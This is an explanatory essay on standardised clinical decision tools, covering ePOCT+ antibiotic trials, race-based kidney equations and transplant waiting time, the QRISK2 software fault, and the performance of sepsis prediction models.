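Suppose a mother brings in an 18-month-old girl who has had a fever and cough for three days. A clinician using e-POCT, the version that Keitel and colleagues tested before ePOCT+, would proceed as follows.

The clinician first looks for severe illness. Severe lethargy, a stiff neck or repeated convulsions would suggest a brain infection. A blood oxygen saturation below 90% would mean severe pneumonia, and a haemoglobin level below 60 g per litre would mean severe anaemia. The girl has none of these signs, and her malaria test is negative.

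A girl over a year old has a cough and a fever and is breathing 46 times a minute. Under the 2014 WHO booklet, a coughing child of her age who takes 40 or more breaths a minute has pneumonia and gets an antibiotic. Because fever speeds up breathing, the program e-POCT compares her rate with that of children of the same age and temperature. If she is in the fastest quarter, it calls for a test of C-reactive protein (CRP), a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation and tends to rise more in bacterial infections. At 80 mg per litre or above, e-POCT classifies the illness as bacterial and recommends an antibiotic. Her result is 30 mg per litre, so it classifies her illness as viral and doesn't recommend one.

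Two clinicians who enter these findings will get the same advice, but they may count her breaths differently, and either can prescribe an antibiotic anyway.

### What the trials found

Keitel and colleagues randomly assigned 3,192 feverish children in Dar es Salaam to clinicians using either e-POCT or ALMANACH, an electronic algorithm closer to the WHO booklet. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 11.5% of children in the e-POCT group, compared with 29.7% in the ALMANACH group. Clinical failure (severe symptoms, pneumonia from the third day or symptoms that persisted after a week) was also less common with e-POCT, at 2.3% compared with 4.1%. Both groups followed an algorithm on a tablet, so the improvement came from better rules and tests rather than from standardisation. However, these were study clinicians working under close supervision.

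The DYNAMIC trial, reported in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023), tested ePOCT+ in ordinary Tanzanian clinics. It randomised 40 primary care facilities, which held 44,306 consultations with acutely ill children under 15 between December 2021 and October 2022. Half of the facilities received ePOCT+ along with CRP and haemoglobin tests, devices for measuring blood oxygen, and visits from mentors every two or three months. Their staff could also compare their prescribing with that of other clinics. The other half provided usual care and used tablets only to record it.

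Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of consultations completed with ePOCT+, compared with 70.1% under usual care. However, clinicians in the ePOCT+ clinics did not use the program in about a quarter of consultations. Even if every child whose treatment went unrecorded had received an antibiotic, the reduction would still have been 34 percentage points.

A fall of that size could be dangerous if some of the children needed the drugs. After a week, 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ group and 3.8% in the usual care group had not improved or had gone into hospital unexpectedly. The trial's design allowed for a relative increase of up to 30% in such failures, and the confidence interval ruled out an increase of more than 10%. Nine children died in the ePOCT+ group and 11 in the usual care group. With so few deaths, the trial could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The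 researchers also lost track of about 15% of the children.

Clinicians reported their own prescriptions and could have left some out. For *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2024), observers sat in on 450 consultations at 18 of the clinics. They saw antibiotics prescribed in 37% of consultations with ePOCT+ and 76% without it, while clinicians' own records for the same weeks showed 31% and 68%. Clinicians therefore under-reported antibiotics in both groups, and this doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

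The results from Rwanda are less reassuring on safety. Kulinkina and colleagues introduced ePOCT+ at 16 health centres, and at 16 others five months later, without randomising them. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 24.5% of completed consultations with the program and 70.5% without it. Recovery after a week was similar. But severe outcomes, nearly all hospital admissions without a referral, affected 0.66% of children at the first 16 centres and 0.36% at the comparison centres (adjusted relative risk 1.88).

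The researchers suspect that the first group had sicker children to begin with, because they found no significant increase when the other 16 centres adopted the program. But the relative risk in that second comparison was 1.64 (confidence interval 0.94 to 2.85), which also suggests an increase and is too imprecise to rule out harm. In Tanzania, where the clinics were randomised, the relative risk of hospital admission without a referral was 1.14 (0.77 to 1.69). The evidence supports the claim that children recover as well with far fewer antibiotics, but it doesn't rule out a small increase in rare, serious complications.

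A decision tree alone may achieve much less. Kulinkina and colleagues report that a similar algorithm in Kenya and Senegal, without CRP or haemoglobin tests and with different mentoring, reduced antibiotic prescriptions by only 15% to 23%. Earlier programs in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso and South Africa had small effects or none. No trial has yet separated the contributions of the tree, the blood test and the mentors in ePOCT+.

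### Instructions for a ventilator

A patient on a ventilator in intensive care needs decisions day and night from changing shifts of staff. Alan Morris, an intensive care physician in Salt Lake City, and his colleagues developed computer protocols for these decisions. A guideline might recommend keeping the patient's blood oxygen adequate without damaging the lungs, but a protocol has to specify what level is too low, which setting to change, by how much, and when to measure again. Clinicians with the same measurements then make the same change.

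East, Heermann, Morris and colleagues (1999) tested such protocols in *Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation*, a randomised trial of 200 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, at 10 American hospitals. The protocols produced 38,546 instructions, about 29 per patient per day, and clinicians followed 94% of them. Patients in the protocol group had less lung injury from overstretching and less organ failure, but they were no more likely to survive.

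Clinicians followed these instructions far more consistently than health workers in Tanzania carried out the examinations that ePOCT+ called for. The two settings differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that machines and laboratory tests provide much of the information in intensive care, while a busy health worker in a Tanzanian clinic has to watch a child's chest and count breaths.

### The argument for standardisation

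Standardisation means making clinicians or sites handle like cases in the same way. The argument that it reduces error, and goes on reducing it, has three premises:

1. A shared standard removes unwanted variation, meaning differences in treatment that depend on the clinician and not on the patient.
2. A shared standard makes departures from it visible.
3. People can study visible departures and use what they learn to improve the standard.

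Radiotherapy for cancer that has spread to the bones is an example of such variation between doctors. According to *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* (Dennstädt, Treffers and colleagues, 2021), a single session relieves pain as well as a course of several, although 20% of patients need treatment again after a single session, compared with 8% after a course. An American guideline proposes one session for most uncomplicated cases. Most radiation oncologists still prescribe several, possibly because of how they are paid or because they don't know the evidence. Some patients therefore make unnecessary trips to hospital because of which doctor they saw.

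The evidence doesn't always support one correct rule, however. An algorithm could recommend a single session for everyone and repeat it if the pain returns, or recommend longer courses more freely to avoid a second treatment. Dennstädt and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm's creator has to choose between them. Morris argues in *Developing and Implementing Computerized Protocols for Standardization of Clinical Decisions* (2000) that a protocol need not be perfect. If several approaches are reasonable, he argues, clinicians should agree on one, because nobody can measure how well an approach works while everyone does something different. This argument is persuasive when the options are close, but weaker when they suit different patients, such as someone who lives next to the hospital and someone who would have to travel for hours.

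Patients with several diseases present a harder problem. *Clinical practice guidelines and quality of care for older patients with multiple comorbid diseases* (Boyd, Darer and colleagues, 2005) applied the relevant guidelines to an imaginary 79-year-old woman with lung disease, diabetes, osteoporosis, high blood pressure and arthritis. Following them all would have meant prescribing 12 drugs, some of which could interact with each other or worsen another of her conditions, even though each guideline might be right for a patient with only that disease. A decision tree cannot have a branch for every combination of diseases, since 10 conditions form 45 pairs and more than 1,000 combinations in all. ePOCT+ largely avoids the problem because most of its patients are children with one acute illness, so its results are poor evidence that standardisation would work equally well for elderly patients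 with many conditions.

Guidelines also become outdated or rest on weak evidence, as Tan and colleagues admit of some they used. Software makes a guideline easier to update because a revised tree can reach every clinic at once, whereas old booklets stay on the shelf, but it spreads mistakes in the tree just as quickly. Someone has to be responsible for regular revisions. In *Evidence-Based Clinical Algorithm for Hypotonia Assessment*, Govender and Joubert (2018) suggest reviewing their algorithm for examining children with low muscle tone about every two years.

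Even a sound standard may not make practice uniform. The observers in Tanzania recorded what share of 14 important symptoms and signs clinicians assessed. The average rose from 26% to 46% with ePOCT+, but the three best clinics reached 60% or more and the three worst stayed below 30%. Differences between clinics accounted for 61% of the variation with ePOCT+ and 35% without it.

#### Box-ticking and justified departures

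The premise that departures are visible assumes that the record is accurate. ePOCT+ required an answer about nearly all of these 14 symptoms and signs before a clinician could continue. Yet the observers found that clinicians asked about convulsions in only 33% of consultations and counted breaths in 29% of the consultations that called for it. The program allowed them to estimate the breathing rate, but many other answers must have been guessed or just clicked through. A reviewer who saw only the tablet data would have concluded that nearly every child had received a full examination.

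This also weakens an otherwise encouraging result. Antibiotic decisions were appropriate in 82% of consultations with ePOCT+ and 51% without it, but the researchers judged them against the clinician's own diagnosis. If a clinician clicks "no fast breathing" without looking, misses pneumonia and gives no antibiotic, that decision counts as appropriate. Forcing clinicians to answer may make matters worse, because they may invent a finding where they would otherwise have left a visible gap. The developers let clinicians estimate the breathing rate partly for this reason, and partly so that mentors could help those who never measured it.

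The opposite mistake is to treat every departure from a guideline as an error. Tan and colleagues give the example of a two-year-old with a cough and a runny nose but no fever, who smiles and plays in the consulting room. A clinician who doesn't ask about every danger sign will score low on adherence to the guideline, but has probably not put the child at risk. A departure is justified if something about the patient makes another course better than the recommended one, given what the clinician could know at the time. Reviewers can't tell a justified departure from carelessness if the record contains only the recommendation and the decision.

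One remedy is to have clinicians record their reasons. Persell, Dolan and colleagues (2010), in *Frequency of inappropriate medical exceptions to quality measures*, tried this at a large American practice. When the software reminded doctors of a recommended treatment, they could enter a medical reason for not giving it, and other doctors reviewed the reasons. The reviewers judged 93.6% of these 614 exceptions appropriate, so counting every exception as an error would usually have been wrong. They judged 19 (3.1%) inappropriate and told the doctors responsible, who then changed the patient's care in eight cases. Those eight would have been missed if the exceptions had simply been ignored.

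Entering a reason takes time, and clinicians in a hurry can choose one as thoughtlessly as they click through a drug alert. In the American practice, doctors knew that colleagues would read what they wrote. A hospital that never reviews the reasons it collects has little basis for expecting them to be honest.

#### Learning from departures

Clinicians in Rwanda rejected about 25% of the diagnoses that ePOCT+ proposed. They rarely refused an antibiotic it recommended, but about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were their own additions. Kulinkina and colleagues conclude that so many additions can't all be special cases and that clinicians need more mentoring. The rate also varied widely between clinicians, which supports this reading. But without recorded reasons, nobody can tell which additions reflected habit and which responded to something the algorithm didn't account for.

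Comparing the children's outcomes wouldn't settle the question either, because clinicians may add antibiotics mainly for children who look sicker. Those children could do worse than others even if every added antibiotic helped. To find out whether the tree should change, researchers would need to compare similar children, or randomise clinics to an old and a new version of a branch.

The history of ePOCT+ shows that revision can work, although clinicians' departures from the algorithm were only part of what prompted it. The developers analysed data from two earlier algorithms to see which signs predicted clinical failure, and used the results to choose what to keep. They also responded to disagreement during testing, when some clinicians selected signs that led to a diagnosis of severe disease and a referral that they thought wrong. The developers highlighted these signs on the screen so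 that clinicians would know what selecting them would lead to.

This kind of learning depends on clinicians noticing when the advice doesn't fit. If they lose the habit of judging for themselves, they will rarely depart from the advice, and the standard will look better than it is. Supporters of algorithms reply that unaided judgement is often worse than people think. Dennstädt and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who showed in 1954 that simple statistical rules typically predicted outcomes more accurately than clinicians did, a result that later studies confirmed. They add that intuition improves only with prompt feedback. A nurse doesn't get that feedback if she never hears what happened to the children she sent home.

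Meehl's comparison leaves open whether a rule plus an attentive clinician does better than the rule alone. A clinician who is wrong more often than the rule may still spot the unusual patient for whom the rule fails. ePOCT+ therefore includes the clinician's judgement in its decision tree. When a child has a fever with no obvious cause, the clinician enters whether the child looks well or unwell. Two clinicians may disagree about this, which brings back some of the variation that the tree was meant to remove. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well such impressions predict illness in these clinics.

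### Guidelines given to language models

A language model can apply the text of a guideline to a doctor's notes without anyone first turning the guideline into a decision tree. Its accuracy depends heavily on how the guideline is presented. Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, put questions about hepatitis C to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model released in late 2023. Its accuracy was 43% without the guideline and 99% when the researchers supplied the guideline as well-organised text and converted the tables and figures into words.

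*Enhancing Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support by Incorporating Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Oniani, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and three other models on invented patients with COVID-19. All four chose treatments better with a guideline than without one, and they scored best when the guideline was arranged as a decision tree. Newer models have since replaced all four and may depend less on the guideline's format. The study did not measure outcomes in real patients.

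The two kinds of software also need different tests. After each change to ePOCT+, its developers can automatically check that the same entries still produce the right advice. A language model's answer can change with the wording of a note, and testers can't try every wording, so a good score on sample cases is only an estimate of how often the model follows the guideline.

This makes departures from the guideline harder to interpret. A clinician who rejects advice from a decision tree that works as designed has departed from the guideline, but when the advice comes from a language model, the model may be the one that departed, so a reviewer has to check both. Developers could reduce the problem by having the model extract findings from the notes, such as the girl's breathing rate and CRP level, and leaving the recommendation to a fixed decision tree. The clinician could then check the extracted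 findings against the patient before acting on the advice.

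## When the standard itself is wrong

A clinician can examine a patient carefully, enter every finding correctly, follow the advice, and still make an error because the standard is wrong. Every colleague who follows the same standard will make that error too, and standardisation will not reveal it because it only exposes departures from the standard.

For years, laboratories in the United States adjusted estimates of kidney function for race, which delayed transplants for thousands of Black patients. In England, a heart-risk calculator gave some patients wrong scores between 2009 and 2016 because the software it was built into misread their records.

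### One blood result, two estimates

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid, in millilitres per minute, that the kidneys filter from the blood, scaled to a standard body size. Measuring it directly requires giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories therefore usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle and builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. People with equally good kidneys can have different creatinine levels, so the equations also include age and sex, and until recently they included race.

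Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, set out the standard equation of 2009 and its replacement. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg per decilitre, they are:

2009: GFR = 141 × 0.9929ᵃᵍᵉ ÷ (creatinine ÷ 0.9)¹·²⁰⁹, then × 1.159 if he is Black

2021: GFR = 142 × 0.9938ᵃᵍᵉ ÷ (creatinine ÷ 0.9)¹·²⁰⁰

For a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL, the 2009 CKD-EPI equation estimates a kidney filtration rate of about 18.5 mL/min/1.73 m² before the race adjustment and 21.4 after it. A white man of the same age with the same blood result gets about 18.5. The 2021 equation gives both men 19.7.

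American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 ml per minute, according to SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients. Under the 2009 equation, only the white man qualifies so far. The Black man's unadjusted figure would have to fall to 17.3 before his adjusted one reached 20. If his kidney function declines by 2 ml per minute each year, he starts to build up waiting time about 16 months later than a white man with identical results.

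### How the adjustment came in and who challenged it

The race adjustment dates from 1999, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces it to a false theory about creatinine and studies with few Black patients. The 2009 equation kept an adjustment, based on data from 8,254 people, of whom 2,601 were Black. In these data, Black participants did have more creatinine on average at the same measured GFR, but the explanation given for the difference was false, and an average difference did not establish that adjusting for race was sensible. Guidelines recommended the equation as the first test of kidney function, and laboratories' computers began to report its result automatically.

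Eneanya, Yang and Reese questioned the practice in 2019, and Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones criticised race adjustments across medicine in 2020. Four members of Congress, including Elizabeth Warren and Cory Booker, then asked the federal agency AHRQ to review such algorithms. The critics argued that race is a social category that gives little information about any one person's body and hides the variety within each group. The equation recognised only two categories, Black and non-Black, so the estimated kidney function of a patient with one Black and one white parent could differ by 16% depending on which category someone chose.

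Some hospitals simply dropped the multiplier. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in July 2020, with Eneanya and Inker among its members, and by the following March both organisations were recommending equations without race. Inker and Eneanya's team developed its replacement from the same data as the 2009 equation, leaving race out when fitting it. They then tested several equations on 4,050 other people whose GFR had been measured directly:

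| Equation | Typical error, Black participants | Typical error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black participants | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

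The errors are medians in ml per minute. Cystatin C is a second substance in the blood that the kidneys clear.

These figures are least informative about the patients closest to a transplant, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the test group had a measured GFR below 30. The group also included too few people of Asian, Hispanic or other backgrounds to show how well the equations work for them, and nobody who was acutely ill.

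### Objections to removing it

Removing race from the equation widened the gap in typical error between Black participants and others, from 3.2 ml per minute with the 2009 equation to 7.6 with the 2021 creatinine equation. Inker and colleagues also varied the share of Black participants in the data from 0 to 100%, which moved error from one group to the other but left the gap unchanged. If two groups differ in average creatinine at the same GFR, no equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex can be right on average for both.

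One reply is that the new equation is no less accurate for Black patients by the measure that matters most in the clinic, the share of estimates within 30% of the true value. That share rose slightly for Black patients, though the increase could be due to chance, and fell by three percentage points for other patients.

The direction of an error matters too. Overestimating kidney function delays diagnosis, referral and transplant. Underestimating it can label healthy people as ill and deny patients drugs that are unsafe for failing kidneys but safe for them. Critics of the change worry about underestimation in Black patients, and about missed kidney disease in everyone else, whose estimates have gone up. Its supporters answer that Black Americans are over three times as likely as white Americans to suffer kidney failure, so late diagnosis is the greater danger for them. More data on accuracy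 will not settle this disagreement, because it is about which errors are worse.

Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine resolves most of the objections to the 2021 creatinine equation. The equation that uses both is nearly unbiased for Black participants, and its gap between groups, 3.0, is about the same as that of the old equation with race. In 2021 few laboratories measured cystatin C routinely, and Inker and colleagues called for cheaper and faster tests. The objections are therefore mostly reasons to order the second blood test when a decision depends on the result.

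### Giving patients back their waiting time

Changing an equation helps future patients but does not undo the delays the old one caused. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based estimates of kidney function from 27 July 2022. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations* explains that people already on the list still had no way to recover the time they had lost. That December, the board voted unanimously to give them a way to recover it.

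From January 2023, every kidney transplant programme had to search its waiting list for Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the race adjustment. Each correction required an old test result that was above 20 with the adjustment and 20 or below without it. The network then backdated the patient's waiting time to the date of that test. Programmes had a year to finish and had to attest that they had done so. OPTN's *6 month waiting time modification 1 year race neutral eGFR monitoring report* counted 6,103 completed corrections by July 2023, but only 12 of 232 programmes had attested.

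By June 2025, 21,119 patients had had their waiting time corrected, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants*. The median gain was 1.7 years. The gains totalled 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 years per patient, so some patients must have lost far more than the median. Of those corrected, 7,484 received a kidney during the study period. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues analysed the records and found that the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change, then levelled off.

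Kidneys are scarce, so moving some patients up the waiting list could move others down. Khazanchi's team found no significant change in the transplant rate for other patients, but the total number of transplants was rising over the same years, which could have hidden a small loss.

The correction also missed many people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that fewer than one in three Black candidates received any time back. Some had never had a kidney test before their kidneys failed, so there was no earlier result to correct. Others may have had the result they needed on file with a health system in another state, and some programmes had more staff to search for it than others. The waiting list also did not include patients who had died or those whose doctors never referred them because their estimates looked healthy.

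### A sound formula with the wrong inputs

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next 10 years. According to *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, its developers published it in 2008 and updated it every year, and other researchers confirmed its accuracy in separate groups of patients. Clinicians in England use the score to help decide who should be offered a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. NICE, which writes the national guidelines, recommends offering one to people whose risk is above 10% if lifestyle changes are not enough. Until 2014, the threshold was 20%.

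About 2,600 general practices used SystmOne, a record system made by TPP with the QRISK2 calculator built in. The calculator could take its inputs from the patient's record, where each diagnosis is stored as a code. QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets of codes, so the software needed a table to translate between them. TPP told Digital Health that some codes were missing and others wrongly matched (*QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*, 2016).

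Suppose the missing code was for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The calculator would score a patient with that code as if her heartbeat were regular, so her score would be too low even though the arithmetic was correct. If her GP cleared the form and typed in her history by hand, the score would be right.

TPP identified the errors in April 2016, according to NHS England's letter to practices, printed in Pulse's *In full*. The letter doesn't explain what prompted the company to look. GP leaders told the magazine that pop-up messages had already been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months, while the calculator kept producing scores. TPP alerted practices to the scale of the problem on 29 April. Its first lists of affected patients went back only to October 2015, though some of the faults dated from 2009.

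The medicines regulator, the MHRA, then ordered TPP to switch off the calculator, as Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports, and GPs used the web version in the meantime. The regulator also began to investigate whether other SystmOne tools had the same fault and why the calculator had stayed on so long. It worked with TPP and the national health data centre on a new translation table, and outside experts validated the calculator before it came back. On 9 June, MHRA (2016) announced that the fault was fixed and that the overall risk to patients was low.

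Between 260,000 and 270,000 patients needed a review, about 100 per practice. Most of the scores had changed only a little, but a small change matters near the threshold. A patient whose true risk is 10.5% but whose score is 9.5% isn't offered a statin. TPP said only a "handful" of patients had crossed a threshold. Pulse had earlier reported that practices were receiving lists of around 20 patients per partner who might need to start or stop statins. Neither figure measures how many people had a heart attack that a statin would have prevented.

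### Wrong rules and wrong implementations

An algorithm can give bad answers because its rule is wrong, even if the software follows it exactly, or because the software implements a sound rule incorrectly. The kidney equation was a wrong rule, or at least one that most specialists came to reject, and laboratories calculated it faithfully. SystmOne implemented a sound rule incorrectly.

Who can fix an error depends on whether the software or the standard is wrong. TPP's programmers could correct a translation table in weeks because everyone agreed what the right answer was. Changing the kidney equation took new research, a task force, and then action by laboratories and the transplant network. People still disagree about the result.

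Clinicians who see one patient at a time can hardly detect either kind of fault. The race adjustment raised estimates by 16%, but even a good kidney equation is off by more than 30% for about one patient in eight. A doctor who measured one patient's GFR and found it lower than the estimate would have had no reason to suspect more than the usual imprecision.

A risk score is even harder to refute. If a patient with a score of 9% has a heart attack, the score may have been right, because a score of 9% means that nine such patients in 100 will have a heart attack or stroke. A GP would need to follow about 1,700 patients with that score for 10 years to have a good chance of noticing that their true risk was 11%.

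A second opinion won't catch an equation's error if the colleague uses the same equation. Clinicians are also under pressure not to trust their doubts. "It's the tool we've been told to use," William Beeby, a representative of British GPs, said of QRISK2. A kidney specialist who had referred Black patients earlier than the reported figures supported would have appeared to be making a mistake.

### Checks that find each kind of fault

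Reference test cases, which are invented patients with known correct answers, can catch a wrong implementation. QRISK2's source code is public, as *Survival Benefits of Statins for Primary Prevention* notes, so anyone can work out the score a given patient should get. But the test data has to reach the calculator the same way real data does. If testers had typed their invented patients into SystmOne's calculator by hand, every test would have passed. They would have needed to store each patient as a coded record, let the calculator fill in its fields from that record, and repeat this for every code a GP might use for each condition.

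Reference cases would not have revealed the error in the kidney equation, however many were used, because the expected answers would have come from the same equation. A wrong rule can be detected only by comparing its results with an independent measure of the truth, such as a directly measured GFR or, for a risk score, a record of who later had a heart attack. The comparison has to cover each group separately, since an equation can be right on average and wrong for a minority. Repeating it every year or so also catches drift in accuracy.

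Comparing groups can also show that a variable should stay. QRISK2 includes ethnicity, and leaving it out would underestimate risk for people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background and overestimate it for Black Caribbean people. One difference from the kidney equation is that QRISK2 predicts future illness, which living conditions contribute to. The kidney equation estimates how well an organ is working today, and it can use cystatin C as a better substitute for race.

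Comparing practices is a weaker check on software. SystmOne's errors raised some risk scores and lowered others, so practices using it could have had about the same average risk scores as those using other systems.

Once someone finds a fault, the institution can help only the patients its version records identify. A useful record shows which version of the formula produced each score, which data it used, and whether a person or the software entered those data. Such records are still needed. *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* notes that NICE has recommended QRISK3 since 2023, but that practices may have to keep using its predecessor, QRISK2, until their software is updated. Two patients with the same history may therefore get different scores for no medical reason.

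The last step is to recall the affected patients. TPP held the records, so it could list these patients and recalculate their scores centrally. The transplant programmes, which had to search for old laboratory reports, could not do this. NHS England advised practices to start with untreated patients whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, and those with a condition that called for a statin whatever their score. The second group was untreated patients whose new score was between 10% and 20%, and the third was people on statins whose new score was below 10%. The fourth was people with untreated high blood pressure whose score had risen past 20%. The data centre traced patients who had moved to practices with other software.

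Recalculating the score could not show whether patients already on statins had needed them. Statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score, so a result of 8% might mean that the patient had never needed treatment or that the treatment was working. NHS England suggested explaining this uncertainty to patients and letting them choose between continuing statins and stopping them for a trial period.

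NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 per affected patient for this work, funded by TPP, for a total of at most about £1.75 million. Practices had to declare that they had contacted everyone on their list who needed a review and had started any necessary treatment, or risk having to repay the money. The scheme opened in February 2017, more than eight months after the repair.

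The new scores used patients' current data, which was the right basis for deciding on treatment. But a patient's score might have risen from 8% to 12% because of the fault or because she was several years older. To find out how many people the fault had harmed, someone would have had to run the corrected calculator on the records as they stood on the day of each original score.

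## Sepsis warnings in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A warning even two hours before anyone suspects sepsis could therefore save lives.

A sepsis predictor recalculates every patient's risk around the clock, whereas QRISK2 calculates a risk when a GP opens a form. The predictor alerts staff when a patient's score crosses a threshold. The hospital chooses the threshold and decides how staff must respond to an alert, and both choices affect how many patients benefit.

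### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version applies a weighted formula to data in the patient's record and produces a new score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had adequately tested it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays (7%). At a threshold score of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

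It caught the other 843 patients, but clinicians had given most of them antibiotics in time anyway. An alert could most plausibly have helped the remaining 183, and staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find each one.

Researchers often summarize such a model's performance with its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Epic model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.63, lower than Epic had claimed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

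Later work at the University of Michigan suggested another weakness. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist there, suspects that some of the model's data reflect doctors' own suspicions, according to *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A doctor who already suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and the model's first version counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Its score could therefore rise because the doctor had acted, when a warning would add nothing new. When researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, the model's success at picking out high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63%, according to an October 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. With only data from before a blood culture, it fell to 53%.

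The commentary also mentions a health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, partly because of alert fatigue.

Even an inaccurate model might help some patients. After staff at one hospital began to use the model, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9% among patients with raised scores who had not yet had suitable antibiotics. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in care could explain the fall.

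### Why most alerts are false

The other Michigan figures follow by subtraction:

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Of the 6,971 alerts, 6,128 (88%) were false. The model alerted staff to 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it, so by Bayes' theorem an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 1.9, from 1:14 to about 1:7, or roughly one flagged patient in eight.

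Where sepsis is rarer, a larger share of the same model's alerts would be false. Among 10,000 patients of whom 2% develop sepsis, it would correctly flag 66 and wrongly flag about 1,670, so 96% of its alerts would be false. If 20% developed sepsis, as might happen in an intensive care unit, about two-thirds of its alerts would be false.

Even a better model can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose it catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 5% of other patients. If 2% of 10,000 patients have sepsis, it would raise 160 true alerts and 490 false ones, so about three out of four alerts would be false.

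Whether a system with a high share of false alerts is worth having depends partly on what staff do after each alert. Eight checks for each true case may be worthwhile if a nurse can rule out sepsis in two minutes. But if each alert leads to blood tests and antibiotics, the seven patients without sepsis bear some of the burden.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

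Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits and admissions at four American health systems. The second version did better at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases at each site, 13% to 26% of the patients the second version flagged had sepsis, about twice the first version's share.

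It also seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model detected, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

The four sites show how much the base rate matters. The model had its highest AUROC at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where it wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet 26% of flagged patients in Oregon had sepsis, compared with 20% in Cleveland, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon.

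Repeated alerts add to staff's workload. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

The model also can't produce a reliable score in the first hour of care without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before one was available, and the researchers excluded them. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all patients with sepsis. The study measured accuracy and did not test whether the second version saves lives.

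### What clinicians did with TREWS alerts

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another predictor, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), with sustained input from nurses and intensive care doctors. It also helps clinicians manage treatment. At one of the hospitals that adopted it, TREWS replaced a fixed rule that triggered a pop-up whenever a patient had at least two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

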